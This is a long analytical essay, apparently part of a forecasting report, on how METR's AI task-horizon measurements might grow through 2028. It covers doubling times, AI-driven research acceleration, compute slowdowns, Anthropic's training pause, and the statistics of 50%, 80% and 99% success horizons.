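In July 2025 METR published a study of horizons in other fields. METR reported similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If task horizons in two fields grow at the same pace, the field with the shorter horizon trails the other by a fixed time. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and screen-based computer tasks is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the recent pace and 37 to 47 months at the long-run pace. When the software horizon reaches 4,060 hours in the table, the horizon for screen-based tasks would be between 40 and 100 hours. This assumes that the ratio holds and that "similar" growth means equal growth. Even a modest difference in doubling times would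 add up over two years.

WeirdML provides a weak check from outside METR. It consists of 17 unusual machine learning problems, such as working out which of five shapes a cloud of points contains. Its creator had no budget for timing people, so they asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores. These estimated horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. That pace is between METR's two. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 226 hours by November 2027 and 1,280 hours by November 2028.

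The language models' time estimates were probably too high. The creator's own estimates for three of the problems, made before looking at the models' answers, were a third as long as the models' for the lowest scores and an eighth as long for the highest. Rescaling all the times to match lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. If the estimated times in TH2 are also more exaggerated for longer tasks, METR's 3.6-month doubling time overstates the real rate of progress, although it may still predict METR's next result.

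WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, also shows no speed-up, since a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of problem. Epoch AI may also have missed a speed-up because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

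The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. In these fields a program can check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for getting things right. The evidence for the recent pace is therefore strongest for the sort of task METR uses, so that pace is a reasonable guide to METR's future measurements but a poorer one to progress on other work.

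Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend on METR's chart is a very poor guide to other work. He compares extrapolations of the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, so horizons can grow slowly on them while growing quickly on TH2. A forecaster could therefore predict every number in the table correctly and still misjudge how much research AI can do.

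### Could the doublings get faster?

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less. The time needed for n doublings is then

3.6 · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 36 months, however large n gets, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. The difference from steady doubling is small for the first year. The horizon would be 166 hours instead of 154 in June 2027, and about 580 instead of 400 in November 2027. By November 2028 it would be 55,000 hours, or 27 work years, instead of 4,060 hours.

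An agent has an infinite horizon if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length that people can do. An AGI should be able to do that, so if AGI is coming, steady doubling has to give way to faster growth at some point. The dispute is over whether that happens by 2028.

One argument that the trend will speed up is that very long tasks need few new skills. To move from one-minute to one-hour tasks, an agent must learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes. A person who can run a one-year project probably has little left to learn before running a two-year one. If the same is true of AI, later doublings of task length should be easier.

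The existing data don't show this happening. Given the steady rise in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found above 30 minutes, any easing would have to begin beyond 30 hours. An agent could also have every skill it needs and still fail, because a longer task has more chances for a fatal mistake. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human time, a 40-hour horizon means one every 58 hours on average, and a 2,000-hour horizon means one every 2,900 hours. To get from the first horizon to the second, the agent has to cut its error rate to one-fiftieth, halving it with each doubling of the horizon.

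The other argument is that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

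Most of the evidence METR could publish is one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

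Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they also cover the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, although METR said it had found no clear bottleneck.

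Another reading is that most of the change was a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress, but argues that results for unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. The two readings lead to different forecasts because a jump is already included in the 40-hour starting value and does not add to later growth, while a faster rate does.

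For the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, a one-time increase in the rate is not enough either. The help that AI gives to research would have to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large it must already be if METR's estimate is right. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (This fits a case in which methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the progress.)

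Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of that speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes methods are improving 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, so researchers have to speed up more, and Cotra's best guess is about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

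From there, Cotra argues, better AI could speed up researchers further, and they would then build better AI sooner. Simply extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year. The main objection, which is part of the same calculation, is that each improvement takes more work to find than the last. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its old rate, and if that help stayed at tenfold, progress would slow again. Whether growth accelerates depends on which of these effects is stronger, and the published evidence covers only about a year.

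Halving the 3.6-month doubling time to reflect METR's factor of two would also be a mistake. The best models in the November update come from the same period of fast progress, so that figure already includes at least part of the speed-up. The two results also don't fit together neatly. On TH1.1, the horizon was doubling every 89 days in the period from 2024, and twice that pace would be a doubling every month and a half. The November figure is more than twice as long. This mismatch shows that METR's estimate is only a loose guide to the next point on the horizon chart. It doesn't refute the estimate, because the suites differ, the capabilities index is not a time horizon, and the assessment covered one company's unreleased models as well as its public ones.

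Past forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth have also been too early. One appeared in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and another forum user replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. In May 2026, METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was still 3 hours 6 minutes. That is a delay of months, which is small for a forecast of this kind, and the curve predicted the general direction of growth better than a seven-month doubling time would have.

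Steady doubling every 3.6 months is therefore the better default for the fast column, though growth could accelerate. The November 2027 checkpoint probably won't distinguish the two, because the 580 hours expected under acceleration is only half a doubling above the 400 expected under steady doubling. A small change in the tasks could produce that difference.

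## What a slowdown would look like and when it would show

A return to doubling every seven months would be a slowdown for a forecaster who expects the recent pace of 3.6 months to continue, but not for one who uses the long-run trend. Forecasts that "progress will slow" or "the trend will continue" are therefore vague unless they specify a doubling time. The three slower paths below all start from a task horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

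In the mildest slowdown, growth falls back to the long-run pace. The horizon still more than triples each year and reaches 131 hours in November 2027. In a harsher one, growth falls to half the long-run pace, so the horizon doubles every 14 months. It reaches about 57 hours in June 2027, 72 in November 2027, 102 in June 2028 and 131 in November 2028, then a work month in spring 2029 and a work year in mid-2033. The remaining possibility is a plateau, where the horizon reaches a ceiling and stays there.

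Nobody can predict the height of that ceiling from the chart, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve but decided against it because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. A plateau can also be mistaken for steady growth at the seven-month pace. If the horizon reached 400 hours in November 2027 and then stopped growing, it would match the fast checkpoint for that month and, a year later, be close to the 431 hours that the seven-month pace predicts, so a reader would have to check both dates to notice the plateau.

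### If growth depends on computing power

AI companies have multiplied their computing power (compute) year after year, and at some point the cost will stop them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to the time horizon. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt = k · A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon and C is the compute a company uses to train a model. A measures how good the company's algorithms are, so A doubles when the company learns to get the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, E is the compute that goes into experiments, λ is how much it helps to run more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The constant k only sets the units.

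Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k · E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that growth gets halfway to this steady state within months, because compute is growing quickly.

The growth rate of the horizon is the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by a number ε. This is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If companies increase training and experimental compute in step, the result is

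growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

If the claim about ε is right, the horizons of models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute should form a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. After giving each combination of family and benchmark its own baseline, they found that a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across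 30 data points and about a 10,000-fold range of compute.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the biggest one with too little data for its size. After a correction for this, the slope was about 0.45 and explained 95%. At that slope, ten times the training compute would raise the horizon 2.8-fold.

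Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two model families as decisive. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test provides little evidence about the training methods introduced alongside the fast growth. The same slope gives an estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as before and that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because the best models reach them later, so more of the growth has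 to happen after compute growth has slowed.

These dates are already outdated, because they are based on growth up to 2025 and the horizon has grown much faster since. The speed-up is also a problem for the equations, because with ε and λ/β fixed, horizon growth can double only if compute growth doubles too. At Anthropic, the one company where METR has looked at internal data, faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration. So the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth can apparently change when companies find better ways to train or do research.

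A forecaster can still use the proportion with an updated ratio. If compute growth halves, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 7.2 months, and one of seven months becomes 14. The same cut in compute growth therefore produces either the mild slowdown or the harsh one, depending on the doubling time before the cut.

### The assumption about researchers

In these equations, compute is the only limit on how fast companies find better algorithms, so more or better researchers make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress takes off without more computing power. Their forecast holds only if the assumption is roughly right, or until such a takeoff begins.

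An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the formula. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this counts only human labor. Suppose AI multiplied research labor tenfold in a year, about the speed-up that Cotra inferred for researchers at Anthropic, while compute grew 3.3-fold. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by only about a quarter, and a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to just under five months. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes steady growth, and labor growing that fast would not have reached a steady rate. Still, it shows that the effect of a compute slowdown depends heavily on how much research AI can do by then.

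OpenAI projects that compute will keep growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues would therefore expect fast horizon growth throughout 2027, so seeing it would not be evidence against their view.

Checkpoints that end in 2028 may not reveal a slowdown that starts that year. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until January 2028 and every 7.2 months afterwards. In November 2028 it would be about 1,550 hours, still far above the 431 hours that the long-run pace would give. The unbroken fast path would give 4,060 hours, 2.6 times as long. A forecaster who expects compute to run short in 2028 therefore needs checkpoints in 2029 and 2030 as well.

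### If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

In early 2026, after METR's new suite had confirmed the faster pace, some forecasters made a different argument for a slowdown, which they expected to come sooner. They attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning. Companies used little compute on it at first, so they could increase it very quickly without their total spending growing faster. They can't keep increasing it that quickly once it takes up a large share of the total.

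Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and multiplies that amount by ten every six months, while its total compute grows 3.5-fold a year. Reinforcement learning's share would be about 29% after one year and reach about half two months later. After that, compute for reinforcement learning couldn't grow much faster than the total. On this argument, the horizon should return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The earlier gains would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon would be about ten times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months.

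The link between reinforcement learning and the horizon may be weaker than that. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had seemed to be fairly compelling arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He wrote that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal without any very large jumps in ability. An end to that scaling may therefore not cause an obvious slowdown.

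The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported for November 2026 is evidence against a slowdown that year. But it comes from a line fitted to many models, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely change it. Comparing Opus 4.6 in February with the best models in November is also inconclusive, because the result depends on whether Barry's adjustment is applied.

The boost from reinforcement learning may also have faded just as something else replaced it. That would fit METR's view that AI became the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic only after late 2025. If so, the old argument was partly right that the boost would fade, but wrong about how fast progress would be. It is still a reasonable basis for giving the seven-month path some probability in 2027, though less than that path deserved in early 2026.

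### When the paths separate

Two paths that start at the same value, with doubling times d1 and d2, differ after t months by a factor of

2^(t/d1 − t/d2)

| Paths compared | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months and 7 months | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 3.6 months and 14 months | 2.4 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 7 months and 14 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 months and a plateau at 40 hours | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
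| 7 months and a plateau at 40 hours | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |

Whether these differences are visible depends on how precise the measurements are. The top of the 95% interval that Cotra gave for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the bottom. If the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, one measurement can be off by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. The gap between the 3.6-month and 7-month paths takes 13.5 months to grow that large, reaching that size in January 2028.

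That is a pessimistic case, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on a suite that had nearly run out of hard tasks. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the same suite was narrower, at a factor of about 2.1 either way. With that precision, a single model could separate the two paths by July 2027, about half a year sooner than if TH2 has too few tasks of 100 to 400 hours.

Pooling several models also helps, up to a point. If each of n models has an error of e doublings, and a share s of the variance is common to all of them, the error of their average is

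e · √(s + (1 − s)/n)

For Opus 4.6, an error of a factor of 3.5 is about 1.8 doublings. Four models with completely independent errors (s = 0) would halve that to 0.9 doublings, a factor of 1.9, and the two paths would separate in under seven months. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. If half the variance is shared, which is only a guess, four models would reduce the error to a factor of 2.7, and the paths would separate in just under 11 months. With an unlimited number of models, the error would still be a factor of 2.4, and separation would take nine and a half months.

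The starting value comes from the same suite, so some of the common error cancels. Some remains because a 400-hour horizon depends mainly on much longer tasks than a 40-hour horizon does. With a handful of models, autumn 2027 is a realistic date for distinguishing the recent pace from the long-run pace. The models should be about equally strong and come from the same few months, because averaging in weaker or older ones would pull the estimate down.

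Estimating the doubling time avoids some of these problems. ErnestScribbler found that this estimate is far steadier than any single horizon. But a long fit hides a recent change, so detecting a slowdown requires fitting the new models separately. If each new model's horizon estimate has an independent error as large as Opus 4.6's, six models spread evenly over a year are too few to distinguish a 3.6-month doubling time from a 7-month one, but nine over 18 months are enough.

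The slower paths are harder to tell from one another than from the fast path. A complete halt at 40 hours would be distinguishable from the fast path by June 2027, even with only one model measured as imprecisely as Opus 4.6. The 14-month path would not be distinguishable from either the 7-month path or a halt until early 2029. A forecaster who sees a 75-hour horizon in November 2027 can be fairly sure that the 3.6-month pace is over without knowing which slower pace has replaced it.

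All these waiting times also start when the paths diverge. If growth slows in June 2027, enough evidence to detect the slowdown arrives in spring 2028 instead of autumn 2027.

### Slow charts and delayed models

Delays in measurement can look like a slowdown. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation and can take much longer to publish the result. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but in May 2027 the newest model METR has measured is three months old. Its horizon would be about 71 hours. Doubling every seven months would give 72 hours in May, so a forecaster who dated the 71-hour result to May instead of to the model's release in February would wrongly conclude that the growth rate had halved.

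When Nguyen and Fithian described METR's chart in October 2026, its last point was still Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added in May with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". Anyone relying on the chart would have seen five months without progress, and then METR reported 40 hours in November. Dating both the starting value and the later one by model release removes most of this error, but it doesn't help with a model that METR never measures.

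METR's chart also covers only public models. If companies start waiting longer to release their best systems, the public horizon will fall further behind the real frontier. The measured doubling time would lengthen for as long as the lag kept growing. If the lag grew from one month to four during 2027, the chart would show nine months of progress for the year. At the recent pace, the public horizon would then reach about 226 hours by the end of the year instead of 400.

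The chart can also flatten because the task suite is saturated or because difficulty suddenly starts rising faster with task length. Progress could have looked too fast in the GPT-4 era because models were then crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length. That can't explain the recent pace, because the best models had passed that range by March 2025.

Deliberate delay really does slow progress, but not for a technical reason. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals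 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the pause may barely delay dangerous capabilities, because research continues in the meantime and the later training run can start with better methods. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's modeling puts the delay at a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. One reader replying to StanislavKrym pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of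 researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the pause.

A three-day delay would lower a reading on the horizon chart by about 2%. A six-week delay across the whole frontier would put the fast path at about 310 hours in November 2027 instead of 400, still well above the 131 hours of the long-run pace. The real effect should be smaller because other companies have not stopped. So if METR reports something near 131 hours, Anthropic's pause will not be enough to explain why a forecast of 400 was wrong.

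Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and finds that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both rely on the project's modeling.

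The delays are short because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. But 126 days is longer than one doubling takes at the recent pace. If a delay of that size had built up by November 2027, the fast path would be at about 180 hours, and a forecaster could easily mistake that for a return to the seven-month pace. That result would be a good reason to expect AGI somewhat later, for as long as companies kept waiting, but only weak evidence that AI had become harder to improve.

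## Choosing a success rate: 50%, 80% or 99%

The checkpoints so far all use the 50% horizon, so they describe work that an agent gets wrong half the time. How much that matters depends on the cost of checking. If a check catches every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a correct result costs on average

(a + c) / p

where a is the cost of an attempt, c is the cost of a check and p is the chance of success. Take a 40-hour task, and count costs in hours of a skilled person's time. If an attempt costs 2 hours and a check costs 3, a correct result costs 10 hours at a 50% success rate and about 6 at 80%. Both are far cheaper than doing the work by hand. If a check costs 30 hours, a correct result costs 64 hours at 50% and 40 at 80%, so the weaker agent wastes money and the stronger one only breaks even.

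If nobody can check the work, half of what an agent with a 50% success rate delivers is wrong. A program that has to pass a set of tests is easy to check, but a security review isn't, because a report that misses a flaw looks just like a report on software with no flaws.

Reliability matters even more when one piece of work feeds into the next. If a project needs ten tasks to all succeed, and failures are independent, it succeeds 11% of the time when each task has an 80% success rate and 90% of the time when each has a 99% success rate.

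### Which threshold each camp cites

People who expect AGI soon mostly quote 50% horizons, partly because that is METR's headline number. Cotra and ryan_greenblatt both state their expectations that way. A better reason is that a low success rate is enough for some purposes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that any success rate at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. An agent that proves one famous conjecture in twenty attempts is extremely valuable if a computer can check the proofs.

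Skeptics of short timelines tend to prefer an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer needs. Naam uses the 80% rate to compare AI companies' in-house results with benchmark extrapolations, and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about 80% horizons.

The split isn't strict, since the AI 2027 scenario predicted fast progress with a curve for the 80% horizon. The forum user who replied to tdo was therefore right to compare that curve with GPT-5's 80% horizon. The curve's value for the end of 2025 was almost ten times as long. Using GPT-5's 50% horizon instead would have made the gap look less than twofold.

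### Converting between success rates

In METR's formula the log-odds of success are zero at the 50% horizon and rise by b each time the task length halves. The horizon at any other success rate p is therefore

T(p) = T(50%) · 2^(−L(p)/b), with L(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The original paper by Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five is 2.32 halvings, and the log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.39, so b is 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that slope gives:

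| Success rate | Horizon | Lag behind 50%, doubling every 3.6 months | Lag behind 50%, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 3 hours | 13 months | 26 months |
| 98% | 27 minutes | 23 months | 45 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 28 months | 54 months |

The lag is the number of halvings, L(p)/b, multiplied by the doubling time. If the best agents manage 40-hour tasks half the time in November 2026, they should manage them 80% of the time by about the end of July 2027 at the recent pace, or in March 2028 at the long-run pace. They should reach 99% in early 2029 at the recent pace, or in spring 2031 at the long-run pace. These lags assume the slope b stays at 0.6. If it fell to 0.4, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about a year at the recent pace, instead of eight months.

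### Ord's constant failure rate

The logistic curve is a convenient shape and doesn't explain why agents fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model a long task is a series of small steps, failing any of them ruins the whole task, and the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of human time. Success then decays with task length the way a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

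p = 2^(−t / T(50%))

Solving for t gives a horizon of T(50%) · log2(1/p). For a half-life of 40 hours, that is about 13 hours at 80%, 6 hours at 90% and 35 minutes at 99%. The model has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. At the recent pace, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about six months after the 50% horizon does.

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve on short tasks and much lower ones on long tasks. For a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts about one success in 1,000 attempts, while the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts about one in 8.

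One test is whether published horizons have the ratio of 3.1 that Ord's model requires:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

All four ratios are above 3.1. They aren't a clean test, because METR calculates both horizons from a logistic curve, but Barry's March note for METR also tried a curve that includes Ord's model as a special case. This is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machines last:

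p = 2^(−(t / T(50%))^k)

A k of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a k below 1 means the failure rate per hour is lower on longer tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons that Barry got from the Weibull curve for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or 0.66 after an adjustment for errors in the human times. The data count against a constant rate, but they don't rule out the Weibull curve's general shape, since it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's usual formula.

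Repeated runs are stronger evidence against the idea that agents fail through random slips. If they did, six runs of a task with a 50% chance of success would all succeed or all fail on only 1 in 32 tasks. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, all the runs agreed about two-thirds of the time. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends mostly on which task it gets. That could also explain why k is below 1. If some kinds of task suit an agent and others don't, the long tasks it still passes are mainly the ones that suit it, so the average failure rate drops. Ord's model could still work with a different failure rate for each task, but it would no longer give a fixed ratio of 3.1.

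Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, so the number of steps in a task doesn't determine their chance of failure. Kwa and colleagues think horizons grew mainly because agents became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

### How wrong are the 80% figures?

METR's 80% horizons are probably too short, mainly because failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve. The March note found that reasonable alternative curves raise these horizons by up to 100% for recent models. When Barry counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

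Errors in the human times also pull the 80% horizon down. If METR records a four-hour task as a one-hour task, the agent may fail it, and the failure counts against the agent at one hour. Recording a shorter task as a one-hour task helps less, because an agent that already passes 80% of one-hour tasks has little room to improve. Barry guesses that correcting for these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%. Combined with the largest effect from the choice of curve, that makes a factor of 2.4, or about four and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

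The correction goes in both directions. Most recent models have shorter 80% horizons when METR leaves out the public tasks, and Opus 4.6's drops from about 70 minutes to about 51.

Barry's best-predicting curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 8 hours 21 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 36 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.2, which corresponds to a slope of 0.58, so the original slope of 0.6 still looks like the right one to use. The ratio of 10 in METR's published figures probably comes from failures on easy tasks. Barry's and METR's fits give different horizons at both 50% and 80%, but they cross at a success rate of about 68%, where each gives roughly three and a half hours.

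Jonas Moss made a more drastic criticism in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories (and 80% horizons are an order of magnitude off)*. Moss seems right about trajectories, at least for the next year. METR found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply, but that comparison only included models up to March 2025. Steady doubling will also still be hard to tell apart from accelerating doubling in November 2027.

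A tenfold error in the 80% horizon is harder to believe. An 80% horizon can't be longer than the 50% horizon, so the 25-minute estimate for GPT-5 is at most 5.5 times too short, unless the 50% estimate is also wrong. If the 25-minute estimate were ten times too long, GPT-5's true 80% horizon would be only two and a half minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this more directly. One of their statistical models lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and averages over those differences. Overall, it predicted success around the 80% level better than the simpler curve did. For the strongest AI models, though, the two give almost the same success rates, which rules out a tenfold error.

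A gap that large can appear if two people mean different things by an 80% horizon. METR's figure averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, which makes the curve flatter than it would be for tasks of typical difficulty. If the slope for typical tasks were 1.2 instead of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 18 hours on those tasks, compared with 8 hours on METR's averaged curve. The 99% horizons would be 2.8 hours and 12 minutes. Someone who can't tell in advance which tasks will be hard needs the averaged figure.

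An 80% horizon inferred from another benchmark can be less accurate than any of METR's. For 1 September 2026, Naam uses a frontier 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a slope of 0.6, that implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three times what METR reported in November. The reconstruction therefore makes the gap between benchmarks and real work look larger than METR's measurements would.

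### Why nobody can measure 99%

An agent must pass about 300 different tasks in a row before we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is under 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, and repeat runs of the same task add little evidence.

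The tasks would also need a fault rate well below 1%. If 2% of them have broken scoring, a perfect agent scores 98% and its 99% horizon is zero. When METR revised its first suite, it dropped or changed 68 of the 170 tasks. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably.

Without that data, the 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under Ord's model, 12 minutes under the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, 4 minutes under the Weibull curve with a k of 0.66, and about one minute under a logistic curve as flat as the one published for Opus 4.6.

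Barry also tried a curve on which agents fail at least 0.5% of the time, however easy the task is, a figure inspired by research on human error. With a slope of 0.6, this curve cuts the 99% horizon from 12 minutes to about 5. If agents fail more than 1% of trivial tasks, they have no 99% horizon.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those doubled every 212 and 213 days in the original paper. This is weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve fitted to each agent's results, and they would double at exactly the same rate if every agent's curve had the same slope. The 99% horizon could instead stay near zero for years and then jump when a company fixes whatever makes its agents fail easy tasks.

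### What retries and checking change

METR's horizons describe single attempts. The agent can test and revise its work during a run, but nobody picks the best of several runs. If attempts were independent and a perfect check could identify any success, four attempts would raise a 50% success rate to 94%.

Retries would help GPT-5 much less, because it failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, four tries raise its overall success rate from 50% to 65%, and no number of tries can raise it above 67%. At a slope of 0.6, even unlimited retries with a perfect check would add only about 1.2 doublings to the 50% horizon, or four months of progress at the recent pace.

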